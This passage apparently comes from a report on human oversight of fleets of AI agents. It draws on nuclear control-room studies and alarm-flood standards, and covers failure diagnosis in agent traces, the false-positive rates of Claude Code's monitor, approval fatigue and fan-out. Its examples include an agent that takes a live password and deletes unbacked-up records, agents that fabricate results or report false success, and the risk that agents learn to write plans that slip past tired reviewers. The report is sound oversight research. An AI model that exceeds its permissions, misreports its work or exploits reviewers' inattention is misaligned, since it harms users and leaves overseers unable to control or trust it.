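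All five groups worked from a touch-screen control panel. One group had only that panel, and each of the other four also had a second screen with one type of safety display: bars, meters, a star-shaped graphic, or a map of pressure against temperature.

Two licensing examiners classified every action an operator took. Operators gained 3 points for a desirable action that was part of the standard procedure and 2 for one that wasn't. They lost 1 point for an ineffective action and 2 or 3 for an undesirable one.

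| Displays available | Mean score | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control panel only | 93.7 | 69.9 |
| Panel and bars | 70.0 | 46.0 |
| Panel and meters | 48.5 | 74.8 |
| Panel and pressure-temperature map | 42.0 | 23.2 |
| Panel and star | 40.0 | 27.7 |

The groups with a safety display averaged about 50 points, compared with 94 for the group without one. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05) and large, at about 0.8 of the typical standard deviation within a group. After a relief valve stuck, the operators without a safety display also kept the reactor's power closer to its target, with a mean deviation of 5.75, compared with about 8.9 for the others.

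Blackman and Gilmore urged caution about this result. Their control panel put all the important readings and controls on one well-organised screen, so it was already a kind of safety display and unlike the panels in any control room of the time. They couldn't establish why the second screen made things worse. They thought the most likely reason was that operators had to divide their attention between two screens, but unfamiliarity with the displays and the experimental task itself were also possible reasons. They concluded that safety displays need thorough testing in operation.

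The scoring raises further doubts. The score adds up points for actions, so an operator who took more good steps scored higher even if the plant ended in the same state. Someone who spent time reading a second screen would probably take fewer steps. The examiners also gave each operator an overall percentage for how well they handled the fault. The groups came out in the same order on this measure, but the differences were not significant.

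The readings from the plant are weaker evidence still. Blackman and Gilmore tested many combinations of reading and fault but reported only the two significant results, and at the usual 5% threshold a couple of those could easily arise by chance. One of them favoured a safety display. After a steam valve closed, the coolant temperature was out of bounds 88% of the time for operators with the pressure-temperature map, against 99% for those with the other three safety displays.

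### Ecological and overview displays

Researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway and two Canadian universities tested ecological displays, which are designed for problems that nobody has foreseen. These displays show the relationships that hold in a working plant, such as the balance between the energy entering and leaving a condenser. A fault disturbs a relationship even if no designer thought of that fault.

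*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment with six licensed crews from a boiling-water reactor, run on a full-scale simulator of their own plant. The experiment compared ecological displays with a computer version of the plant's original panels and with an improved version of those panels. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the results describe one operator in each crew. Each crew went through six scenarios, three covered by the plant's procedures and three that required the crew to work out a solution. An expert awarded points for actions agreed on beforehand, scoring the minutes before the first alarm separately from the 30 to 40 minutes after it.

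Operators with the ecological displays were clearly better at noticing unanticipated problems before the alarm. In the other situations, operators performed about equally with all three types of display. This pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variation in performance. The theory behind the design had also predicted an advantage in solving unanticipated problems after the alarm, but none appeared.

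Lau and colleagues adjusted their performance estimate for the workload that operators reported. The newer displays had lowered workload compared with the original panels, so the estimate excludes any help they gave by making the job easier. With only six operators, one or two unusual people could also have shaped the result.

Overview displays keep the main readings permanently visible to the whole crew, usually on a large screen at the front of the room. In *Measuring Nuclear Control Room Operators' Performance in the Context of Overview Displays*, Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald (2024) asked 25 licensed operators quick questions about a simulated plant, such as the total flow in an emergency water system. Each operator answered using the overview alone, the workstation alone, and both together.

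Twelve of the 25 operators used an overview that matched the workstation's design. They answered 90% of questions correctly and took about nine seconds per question. The other 13 used an overview made of eight tiles with different colour codes. They answered 86% correctly and took about 15 seconds per question. Neither study found a significant difference between having the overview, the workstation or both. In the second study, operators were least accurate when they had both, a non-significant difference that would fit the Idaho result.

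Fernandes and colleagues suspect that the mismatch in design slowed the second group. But that group included operators from a different type of reactor, who took about twice as long as their colleagues, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. The task also didn't test whether operators could find the right page or work out what was wrong, because the researchers had already opened all the necessary screens and the operators only had to look up numbers. An overview should be most useful for finding pages and diagnosing problems.

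In earlier studies at Halden, crews handled whole scenarios in a real reactor control room, with conflicting results. In a 2019 study summarised by Braseth and Fernandes, an overview display improved situation awareness and performance, reduced workload and narrowed the gap between better and worse crews. In a follow-up a year later, crews performed acceptably with and without the display, and the researchers found no clear effect on workload or communication. The 28 operators whom Braseth and Fernandes interviewed mostly liked having an overview. They valued a fixed picture that needed no navigation and that everyone could see, but complained about small text and alarm graphics that didn't stand out enough. Only one of their eight crews had used such a display before.

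### What the mixed record supports

The Westinghouse and Idaho results conflict less than they seem to. The Westinghouse crews worked in a full-scale control room, where the display combined readings they would otherwise have had to gather separately. The Idaho operators already had everything on one screen, so the second screen added little and still took up attention. For someone who oversees agents through a single well-organised screen, a separate safety display could do more harm than good. Adding the critical variables to the existing screen seems safer.

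The best-supported benefits are narrow. The Halden crews noticed unforeseen problems earlier when the display showed how readings should relate to each other, and the Westinghouse crews caught mistakes when it showed the effect of their actions. The evidence for both is weak, because the Halden finding comes from six operators and the Westinghouse finding from examples without a comparison group. Still, both findings fit the way diagnoses go wrong in Rasmussen's model.

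None of these experiments shows that a summary screen improves diagnosis in general, but they were too small to rule out a useful benefit. A comparison in which 12 people try both conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. The 2024 studies could easily have found no significant effect even if a display helped moderately.

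### Finding the faulty step in an agent's trace

Much of the recent research on agents tests a harder form of diagnosis than any of these experiments. After a group of agents fails at a task, someone has to find the step in the trace where it went wrong.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the first large test set, Who&When, from the failures of 127 systems of cooperating agents. They call an error decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would turn the failure into a success. If a trace contains several decisive errors, they treat the earliest as the failure step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines the failure step as the earliest point from which every possible continuation fails.

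The two definitions can identify different steps. Suppose the agent in the shop reads the live password at step 20, connects to the live database at step 31, and at step 34 deletes records that have no backup. If the agent would have used the test database if it had not read the password, the decisive error is step 20, but the loss becomes inevitable only at step 34. To prevent a repeat, an engineer needs to know the decisive error. An overseer needs both steps to work out how much time there was to intervene, which here is about 19 minutes (14 steps at 45 decisions an hour).

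Diagnosis is slow even for experts. Three specialists spent a total of 84 hours labelling the 184 failures in Who&When, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and sometimes had to discuss a case before they agreed. The shop's overseer had only twenty minutes before the deletions reached the unpaid orders, so they would have to block the deletions before attempting a full diagnosis.

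Zhang and colleagues then gave the task to language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o. The best method for naming the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for finding the step was right in only 14.2%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that naming the agent is easier because an agent usually acts many times in a trace, and picking any of its steps identifies it.

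When the model read the whole trace at once, it was best at naming the agent at fault but poor at finding the step where the error occurred. When it judged the trace one step at a time, it found the step more often but missed the wider context. Accuracy fell as traces grew longer, and on traces of 93 to 130 steps, every method almost always failed to find the exact step. On the long traces of a hand-built system, the model that read everything at once came within five steps of the error 43% of the time, which might still save a reviewer a lot of reading.

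These figures are old by the standards of the field. *DoVer* (2025) repeated the test with better prompts and raised GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying the faulty step from 6% to 24%. In 14 cases that were hard to label, the newer GPT-5's answers matched the official ones only 7% of the time, against 24% for GPT-4o. *DoVer* attributes this partly to the question itself, because it is often unclear which single step to blame for a whole failed session. A display that highlights one step as "the cause" would hide this ambiguity, and an overseer who trusts the highlight may stop looking for other causes. Showing several candidate steps with the evidence for each would reduce that risk.

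Automatic diagnosis may be more useful for analyzing many failures together than for explaining a single one. In the hand-built system that Zhang and colleagues studied, all the methods correctly identified which agent caused the most failures, even though they were wrong about many individual cases. An overseer could use counts of failures per agent to decide which kind of agent needs fixing.

The counts are reliable only if the errors aren't all in the same direction. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in one part of a benchmark, the software around the agents, not an agent, produced the final answer in almost half of the runs. A method that learned to attribute a failure to the web-browsing agent whenever an outside service returned an error would score well on such a benchmark but lead engineers to investigate the wrong component.

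The same work suggests that the evidence for a better diagnosis is often already in the trace. In 72% of failed runs, something recorded before the failure contradicted the error, and in 88% of those cases (about 63% of all failed runs), no agent acted on it. A display could show such contradictions, for example "agent reports 40 files saved" next to "12 files found". But signs of failure are easy to find in a run already known to have failed, so before turning contradictions into warnings, a designer would also need to know how often they occur in runs that succeed.

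A short label helps an overseer less than the contradiction itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* labelled 44 runs "incorrect verification" because a check had missed an error. These errors included 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications and six faulty handovers between agents. An overseer who saw only the label would know that a check had failed, but not what the check should have examined.

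### Interfaces for reading traces

People rarely read traces in full. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb for oversight. It also cites a study of four software engineers who paid less attention as a task went on. Several groups have therefore built interfaces that summarise a trace and let the reader open the details.

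In *AgentStepper*, Hutter and Pradel (2026) divided 12 students and doctoral researchers into two groups. One group read ordinary logs, while the other used an interface that summarized each event in one sentence and showed every change the agent made to the code. Both groups answered questions about one trace and had 12 minutes to find a bug in each of two others.

*DiLLS* (2026) describes an interface that arranges a trace in three layers, from the overall plan down to single operations, and marks which parts failed. Twelve developers of agent systems each spent 20 minutes on one failed run using this interface and 20 minutes on another using a plain log. *HANSEL* (2026) describes a tool that picks out the evidence behind a web agent's answer so people can check the answer afterwards.

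| Study | Measure | Ordinary display | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hutter and Pradel | Questions about the trace, median score | 64% | 67% |
| Hutter and Pradel | Bugs found | 17% | 60% |
| Hutter and Pradel | Frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| *DiLLS* | Failures reported per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| *DiLLS* | Confidence, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| *HANSEL* | Correct result when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
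| *HANSEL* | Correct result when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |

The increase in bugs found is the most striking result, but the evidence for it is weak. For each bug, three of the five people with the new interface found it, compared with one of the six without it. Hutter and Pradel report these differences as statistically significant. However, if the interface had no effect, chance alone would put at least three of the four people who found a given bug in the group of five about one time in five.

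The proposed explanation for the improvement is convincing, though. In one of the two traces, a tool reported success although it had not applied the agent's change to the code. Readers of the log saw the success message, while users of the new interface could see that the code had not changed. The same kind of feedback helped the Westinghouse crews, and an overseer's screen could provide it by showing the state of the affected system after every important action.

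People in the *DiLLS* study reported more failures with the new interface than with the log and felt surer about them, but nobody checked whether the reported failures were real causes. They also agreed with each other more. All three people who examined a run reported 58% of its failures with the new interface, compared with 20% with the log. More of them may have found the real causes, or the interface may have led them all to the parts it had marked as failed.

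*HANSEL* compared people's results with correct answers and found no significant difference between its two conditions (p = 0.29). When the agent was wrong, people who had the evidence picked out for them still ended up with a wrong result about a third of the time.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors when they read an ordinary list of an agent's steps. A redesigned interface improved their confidence more than their accuracy, according to the summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. For an overseer, this extra confidence could be worse than no improvement, since someone who feels sure has less reason to check a second source. A company that chooses a display because its staff feel more confident with it may choose the one that best hides their mistakes.

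People who oversee AI agents can test a diagnosis by changing a step and rerunning the task, which a reactor crew could never do. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes a tool that lets developers return a group of agents to an earlier point, edit a message and run the task again. If the edit removes the failure, the suspected step probably contributed to it.

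One successful rerun after an edit proves little, because agents don't behave the same way every time. If a task succeeds 40% of the time without any edit, three reruns in a row will all succeed about 6% of the time. The reruns must also use a copy of the system, since an agent that deleted live records the first time may delete more. The method is therefore better suited to diagnosis after an incident than to an emergency.

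## Which events should raise an alarm

An overseer who is busy with one agent's trace can't also watch the other 99 agents. An alarm interrupts that work when something else can't wait. Interruptions make the overseer lose track of the first problem, and people soon learn to ignore alarms that usually mean nothing.

### What deserves an alarm

An event deserves an alarm if a person has to respond, the response can still come in time, and there is something useful to do. Other events can go to a log, a task list or a status light that doesn't interrupt anyone. The online shop would have several kinds:

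| Event | Must a person respond? | Is there time? | What can the person do? | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent retries a failed search | No | – | – | Log |
| Live orders disappear at 300 a minute | Yes | About 20 minutes | Block deletions | Alarm |
| One command would erase the live database | Yes | No | Nothing, once it runs | Automatic block |
| Nobody has tested the backup for a month | Yes | Days | Run a test | Task list |
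| The model supplier is slow today | No | – | Wait | Status light |

For the single command, the overseer needs an alarm only if the blocking software fails.

The alarm also has to come early enough for the overseer to act on it. Suppose the shop's overseer needs three minutes to notice the alarm and put other work aside, five to choose a response, and two to carry it out. At 300 deletions a minute, the agent deletes 3,000 orders in those ten minutes. The alarm must therefore sound while the agent still has at least 3,000 old orders to delete before it reaches the unpaid ones.

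IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, uses the term alarm rationalisation for reviewing every possible alarm against agreed principles and recording the reason for each one. If the record must also name the response, weak alarms are easy to spot. For example, nobody could write a useful instruction for an alarm that reads "unusual agent behaviour", but the obvious response to an alarm for live records deleted outside an approved job is to block deletions and then find the agent.

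### How many alarms one person can handle

Refineries and chemical plants have had numerical targets for alarms since 1999, when the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published a guide known as EEMUA 191. Emerson (2016), a maker of control systems, describes its benchmarks as the first to circulate widely. The fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). There are also two international standards for the process industries, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, which EEMUA describes as aligned with its guide. The usual targets are:

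| Situation | Target for one operator |
| --- | --- |
| Steady operation | About one alarm every ten minutes |
| First ten minutes after a major upset | No more than about ten alarms |
| Shares by priority | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than a person can read and act on them. IChemE gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example, and considers the flood over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

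If alarms arrived independently at an average of one every ten minutes, a given ten-minute period would have about a one in 100 million chance of containing more than ten. Such a flood would happen roughly once every 1,900 years. Real plants have floods much more often because a single fault can set off dozens of alarms, so a low average rate does little to rule out a flood in an emergency.

The targets apply to each operator, however much equipment they run. If someone oversees 1,000 agents and can handle six alarms an hour, each agent can raise an average of only about one alarm per week of continuous running.

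Six alarms an hour may be too many for someone overseeing AI agents. EEMUA's guide came from users of industrial alarm systems, and a plant operator can often respond to an alarm by following a short procedure. Specialists took about 27 minutes per failure to find the faulty step in an agent's trace. If each alarm needed a full diagnosis, six an hour would create more than two and a half hours of work every hour.

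According to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), ISA-18.2 treats alarm management as a process that needs continuous attention. For agents, that would mean at least counting the alarms again after every model change.

### The flood at Milford Haven

The standard example of an alarm flood is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lightning from a severe thunderstorm that morning started a fire, which shut down the unit that supplied the site's cracking plant. During the morning, staff shut down every unit in that plant except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

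A valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open, a false indication like that of the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island. Pumps kept adding liquid to the vessel until it was full. The liquid then escaped through the relief system towards the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. The flare system could not handle so much liquid, and a pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, some five hours after the first disturbances.

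In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had divided the alarms equally, each would have had about 125 in ten minutes, more than twelve times the level at which an alarm flood begins.

HSE found that too many alarms had made the operators' response less effective. The control-room graphics also gave no overview of the process, which might have shown liquid entering the vessel and none leaving it, even though the valve indication was wrong. Fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion, because HSE also blamed poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

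### Ways to cut the number, and what they can hide

Prioritising means ranking alarms by how serious the consequences are and how soon someone must act. It helps only if few alarms rank high. At Milford Haven, about 87% of alarms had high priority, so the ranking gave the operators little guidance. Even a good ranking can put the first sign of serious trouble near the bottom. In the shop, an alarm for an agent reading a shared configuration file would rank low, even though the agent gets the live password from that file.

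Grouping combines related alarms into one. If 40 agents lose access to a database because somebody changed the password, the overseer needs one alarm with a count, not 40 copies. But if one of those agents then searches other files for a password that works, the overseer won't see this when the software groups alarms by error message. Grouping by what the agents did next would keep that agent separate.

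Suppression by state hides alarms that are irrelevant under present conditions. For example, a low-flow alarm is useless for a pump that somebody has switched off. In the shop, the software could suppress the deletion alarm during a planned two-hour clean-up. But another agent might delete live records during that time, or the suppression might continue after the clean-up ends. It is safer to suppress the alarm only for the agent doing the clean-up and the records it has permission to delete, and to set an end time.

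Shelving lets the overseer temporarily silence one alarm, such as one that keeps going off for the same harmless script. People forget what they have shelved, so the screen should list each shelved alarm with the time remaining. Three Mile Island had a much cruder control. According to the NRC's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, one button silenced every alarm sound and stopped every flashing light at once.

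A first-cause display shows which alarm in a burst came first, on the theory that it is closest to the cause. This works when all the alarms follow from one fault. Three Mile Island had two, and the display would have pointed the crew to the feedwater pumps, which stopped 13 seconds before the relief valve stuck open. The order can also be wrong if data arrives at different intervals. If the shop's billing figures arrive hourly and its deletion counts every second, a spending problem that began first will show up last. The software has to sort events by when they happened, and the overseer has to remember that there may be a second fault.

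All five methods rely on someone guessing correctly which alarms will be unimportant. The display should therefore always show the status of the critical functions, regardless of these methods, just as Calvert Cliffs kept its seven alarm windows on every page. Then, if an alarm about one agent is wrongly hidden, the overseer may still see that the shop is losing customer records.

### An experiment with alarm displays

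In the same study, published in 2000, the NRC tested some of these methods on six crews of two professional operators. The crews worked at Halden in a full-scale simulator of their own plant. The researchers compared eight alarm systems, and each crew used each system in one simple and one complex scenario, for 96 trials in all.

The systems differed in three ways. First, some showed alarms as tiles, which stay in one place and light up, some combined fewer tiles with message lists, and others built the alarms into diagrams of the plant. Second, the software removed no alarms, only nuisance alarms, or both nuisance and redundant alarms. Third, it either suppressed the less important alarms until operators asked for them or moved them to a separate low-priority list that was always visible.

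Removing nuisance alarms cut the total by about 50%, and removing redundant ones as well cut it by about 75%. Yet this had modest effects on how well the crews controlled the plant, did their tasks and understood the situation. All the crews detected and handled every disturbance. When alarm design did matter, its effect usually depended on how complex the scenario was.

The researchers concluded that no flaw in the experiment had hidden differences between the alarm systems. They attributed the result to alarm systems that were all fairly well designed, a control room with plenty of other information, and operators who changed how they looked for information to suit each system. But with six crews, a difference between two systems must be very large, about 1.4 standard deviations, for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment also didn't include a badly designed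 system like the one at Three Mile Island, so it can't show how much fixing a bad system would help a crew.

The operators' preferences were clearer. They wanted as many alarms removed as possible, and they did not name any important information they had lost across the 16 scenarios. They preferred suppression to the low-priority list, which seldom held anything useful and which they feared mistaking for the main list. They still wanted to be able to look up suppressed alarms, for example to confirm what had happened.

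Operators liked tiles because they could find important alarms quickly, particularly early in a disturbance. Later they wanted the message lists, which gave the order of events and exact values. When many alarms came at once, they stopped using the lists, partly because they disliked scrolling and knew that some alarms were on pages they couldn't see. The NRC suggested combining tiles, lists and alarms within the diagrams. A scrolling feed of alerts from agents has the same weakness as the message lists, and most overseers would probably stop using it when they had the most alerts to read.

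### Rare harm and false alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 1,000 agents each take 20 consequential actions an hour, and one action in 10,000 is harmful. An automated monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In an hour:

- actions: 1,000 × 20 = 20,000
- harmful actions: 20,000 ÷ 10,000 = 2
- correct alerts: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9
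- false alerts: 19,998 × 0.01 ≈ 200

The overseer gets about 202 alerts an hour, and fewer than 1% are real, so dismissing every alert unread would be right more than 99% of the time.

To keep total alerts to six an hour, the monitor can raise only 4.1 false alerts in 19,998 harmless actions. Its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.02%. About one alert in three would then be real.

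Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measured rates for Claude Code's two-stage monitor. In the first stage, a model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. In the second, the model reasons about whatever the first stage flagged. The table applies these rates to the fleet of 1,000 agents.

| Monitor | Harmful actions detected | False-positive rate | Alerts per hour | Share that are real |
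| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed monitor | 95% | 1% | 202 | 0.9% |
| Anthropic, first stage only | 93.4% | 8.5% | 1,702 | 0.1% |
| Anthropic, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 82 | 2% |
| Needed for six alerts an hour | 95% | 0.02% | 6 | 32% |

The second stage cuts false alerts by a factor of about 20, but it raises the share of harmful actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. The false-positive rate is still 20 times too high for an overseer who can handle six alerts an hour.

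Anthropic's monitor on its internal platform blocks only about one decision in 47,000. But those decisions presumably include many trivial steps, such as reading files, and the low blocking rate is not evidence that the monitor catches most of the harm.

Narrowing what can raise an alarm may be easier than building a better monitor. Suppose only 2,000 of the 20,000 actions are hard to reverse, and they account for 1.8 of the two harmful actions an hour. If only those actions can alert a person, the original monitor produces about 22 alerts an hour, of which 8% are real. To stay within six alerts an hour, the monitor then needs a false-positive rate of about 0.2%, ten times the rate allowed when any action can raise an alarm. The other harmful actions, about one every five hours, are reversible and can wait for a later review.

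It also helps if a false positive interrupts the agent instead of the person. When Anthropic's monitor blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. The software escalates to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If false blocks were independent, three in a row would occur by chance about once a month in the fleet of 1,000. Blocked agents often try something similar next, so the real figure would be higher. However, an agent that tries once to delete the live database and then gives up raises no alarm under this rule, although its overseer would probably want to know. A few kinds of attempt should therefore alert a person even when the block works.

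The overseer has to judge which of the remaining alerts are real. The NRC describes an alarm system and its operator as two detectors in a row, each with its own threshold for deciding that something is wrong. When real events are rare, operators expect false alarms and look for other evidence before they act. The display can save them time by putting that evidence next to the alert. In the shop, it could show the database's own count of deleted orders beside the monitor's assessment of the agent.

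### Approval requests as alarms

An approval request is also an alarm, because it stops an agent's work until someone answers. Most requests should not be alarms, because users nearly always approve them. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. An experiment in the same announcement gives better evidence of carelessness than the approval rate does. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands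 that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed. At that rate, a person who reviews every action after the monitor would catch about one in twenty of the commands it misses.

The testers had less to lose than people working on their own code, so the 13.6% may be too low for real work. The dangerous commands were also obvious, which probably helped the monitor. Anthropic sells the product and published the results to justify making automatic checking the default. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

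Users also change their settings to get fewer requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all requests switched off. These users have in effect shelved the alarm permanently, so dangerous commands can run without approval, just as harmless ones do.

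Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who rely on agents gradually lose the knowledge and critical habits they need to judge the agents' work, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the agents may learn to produce plans like that, which make careful review even less likely.

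The experiment with the testers is direct evidence of the decline within a session. The long-term loss of skill is less certain, because much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from developers' accounts of their own experience. They present the feedback loop as a risk and don't claim to have observed it.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. They concede that better explanations and logs help, but argue that these won't solve the problem because a tired reader won't study them closely.

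### Asking less often

The simplest remedy is to sort actions by how easily someone can undo them. Anthropic's automatic mode has three tiers. Actions that change nothing, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, because version control keeps the earlier text and a person can review the changes later. Everything else goes to the monitor, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The monitor should never approve some of these, such as sending code or secrets outside the organisation, so the user has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

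Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar limits on what agents may do without approval. They also suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and the person reviews all the changes together. Twenty edits to one file are easier to understand together than as 20 separate requests. Batch review suits only reversible work, because the person sees the changes after the agent has made them.

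A company can check whether its overseers are still paying attention by timing their reviews. If requests become more complicated but review times stay the same or fall, the overseers have probably stopped reading closely. The company can also plant known errors. An overseer who normally catches 80% of them would miss five in a row only about once in 3,000 tries, so a run like that is a good reason for a break or a change of shift. But planted errors add to the overseer's workload, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use such measurements for surveillance or performance reviews.

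Software could also avoid interrupting people about things they have already seen. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, trained a program to choose what to highlight for someone watching four delivery drones. The screen shows eight readings for each drone, such as battery level and wind speed. A model of eye movements predicts where the person looks, and the program uses it to keep track of what the person believes about each reading. It learns to keep this penalty low:

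penalty at each step = sum over all readings of (importance × gap between the true and believed values) + 500 × number of highlights

Whether a rotor works has a value of 0 or 1 and an importance of 100, so a person's mistaken belief that a rotor is working adds 100 to the penalty at every step. A highlight that lasts one step adds 500, so it is worthwhile only if it ends the mistake more than five steps sooner.

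In one simulated case, a drone met dangerous winds just as a failed rotor recovered. The program highlighted the rotor, then removed the highlight once the simulated person had looked at both readings. A fixed rule that highlights every critical reading for five seconds might have kept drawing attention to the wind.

These results are preliminary. Klößner and colleagues used only simulated people, and the program sometimes failed to highlight an event when doing so would probably have helped. People can also look at a reading without understanding it, as the crew at Three Mile Island did with the temperature below the relief valve. Until someone tests the idea on real overseers, it seems better suited to minor signals. An alarm about a critical function should stay on until a person responds to it.

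### Approvals worth keeping

There is still a good case for requiring human approval for a short list of actions, because of the kind of mistake the monitor makes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. The person who gave the instruction knows what it meant and can settle the matter with one answer, so in a large fleet the approval request should go to that person, who may not be the overseer.

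The list has to be short because reviewing ordinary actions costs more than it saves. Suppose, using invented figures, that one listed action in 1,000 is harmful and each harmful one costs $100,000, so the expected loss is $100 per action. A monitor that catches 89% of the harm reduces this to $11. If the reviewer's time costs $1 per request, approval pays for itself only if the reviewer catches at least about 9% of the remaining harm. For an ordinary action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1,000 of damage, the expected loss after monitoring is about one cent, so even a perfect reviewer would save much less than the $1 the review costs.

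The paid testers caught only about 5% of what the monitor missed, below the 9%. The case for approval therefore depends on people paying more attention when requests are rare and important. Some indirect evidence supports this, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. But people may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the comparison doesn't show how many dangerous actions they would catch.

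Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems, and says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer says he uses auto mode for all of his own coding but returns to manual review when the agent's work affects other teams.

The NRC's guidance on control-room software similarly requires confirmation before an extensive change, particularly one that is hard to reverse. It recommends a message that names what the user is about to lose, such as "CONFIRM deletion of entire FEEDWATER file?" rather than "CONFIRM DELETE". It also calls for an undo command for every user action. Applied to agents, this would shorten the list of actions that need approval.

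The shop's list might include deleting live records, making large payments, publishing anything outside the company, widening an agent's permissions and switching off monitoring. A request to delete orders should show how many are live, when someone last tested the backup and whether an approved job covers the deletion. These requests must also fit within the overseer's limit of six interruptions an hour. If overseers still approve most of the planted errors, the shop should stop counting their approval as a safeguard and make the actions reversible instead.

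## How many agents one person can oversee

A person who can handle six interruptions an hour might be able to oversee three agents or a thousand, depending on how often each agent needs attention. Robotics researchers have studied how many robots one person can operate at once since the early 2000s, and they call this number the fan-out.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the idea that a robot does worse the longer its user ignores it. In their example, a robot crosses a field of trees and rocks towards a target. The user gives it a compass direction, and it drives until it meets an obstacle and stops. Neglect time is how long the user can leave the robot alone before its progress falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the user must then attend to it to restore acceptable progress.

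Each robot goes through a repeating cycle of neglect and interaction, so the share of the user's time that it takes up is:

attention demand = interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)

The fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the user's time:

fan-out = 1 ÷ attention demand = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose an agent works well alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. The agent takes up 4 ÷ 24, or one sixth, of the overseer's time, so the fan-out is six. While the overseer deals with one agent, the other five are working.

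Either doubling the neglect time to 40 minutes or halving the interaction time to 2 minutes would raise the fan-out to 11. A display can shorten the interaction time by putting everything the overseer needs for a decision in one place. But improving one time can make the other worse. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but the user would spend so long writing the instructions that the total demand on their attention would rise. They also point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time without increasing the amount of work it does.

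When agents differ, the fractions of the overseer's time they need add up, and the total can't exceed one. An agent on a difficult design task that needs 10 minutes of every 20 takes up half of the overseer's time, which leaves room for three agents that need a sixth each. Mixed teams are also common in research on unmanned vehicles. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulation in which one person directs aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles together.

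Neglect time is hard to measure. Researchers can start a robot in random places and time how long it keeps making progress, or record how long real users leave it alone. The second method also measures trust, because users who distrust a robot step in sooner. Olsen and Goodrich found that users often intervened before the robot had detected any problem, for instance when it was heading quickly towards its target but into a dead end. Similarly, a coding agent can pass every test while building the wrong feature.

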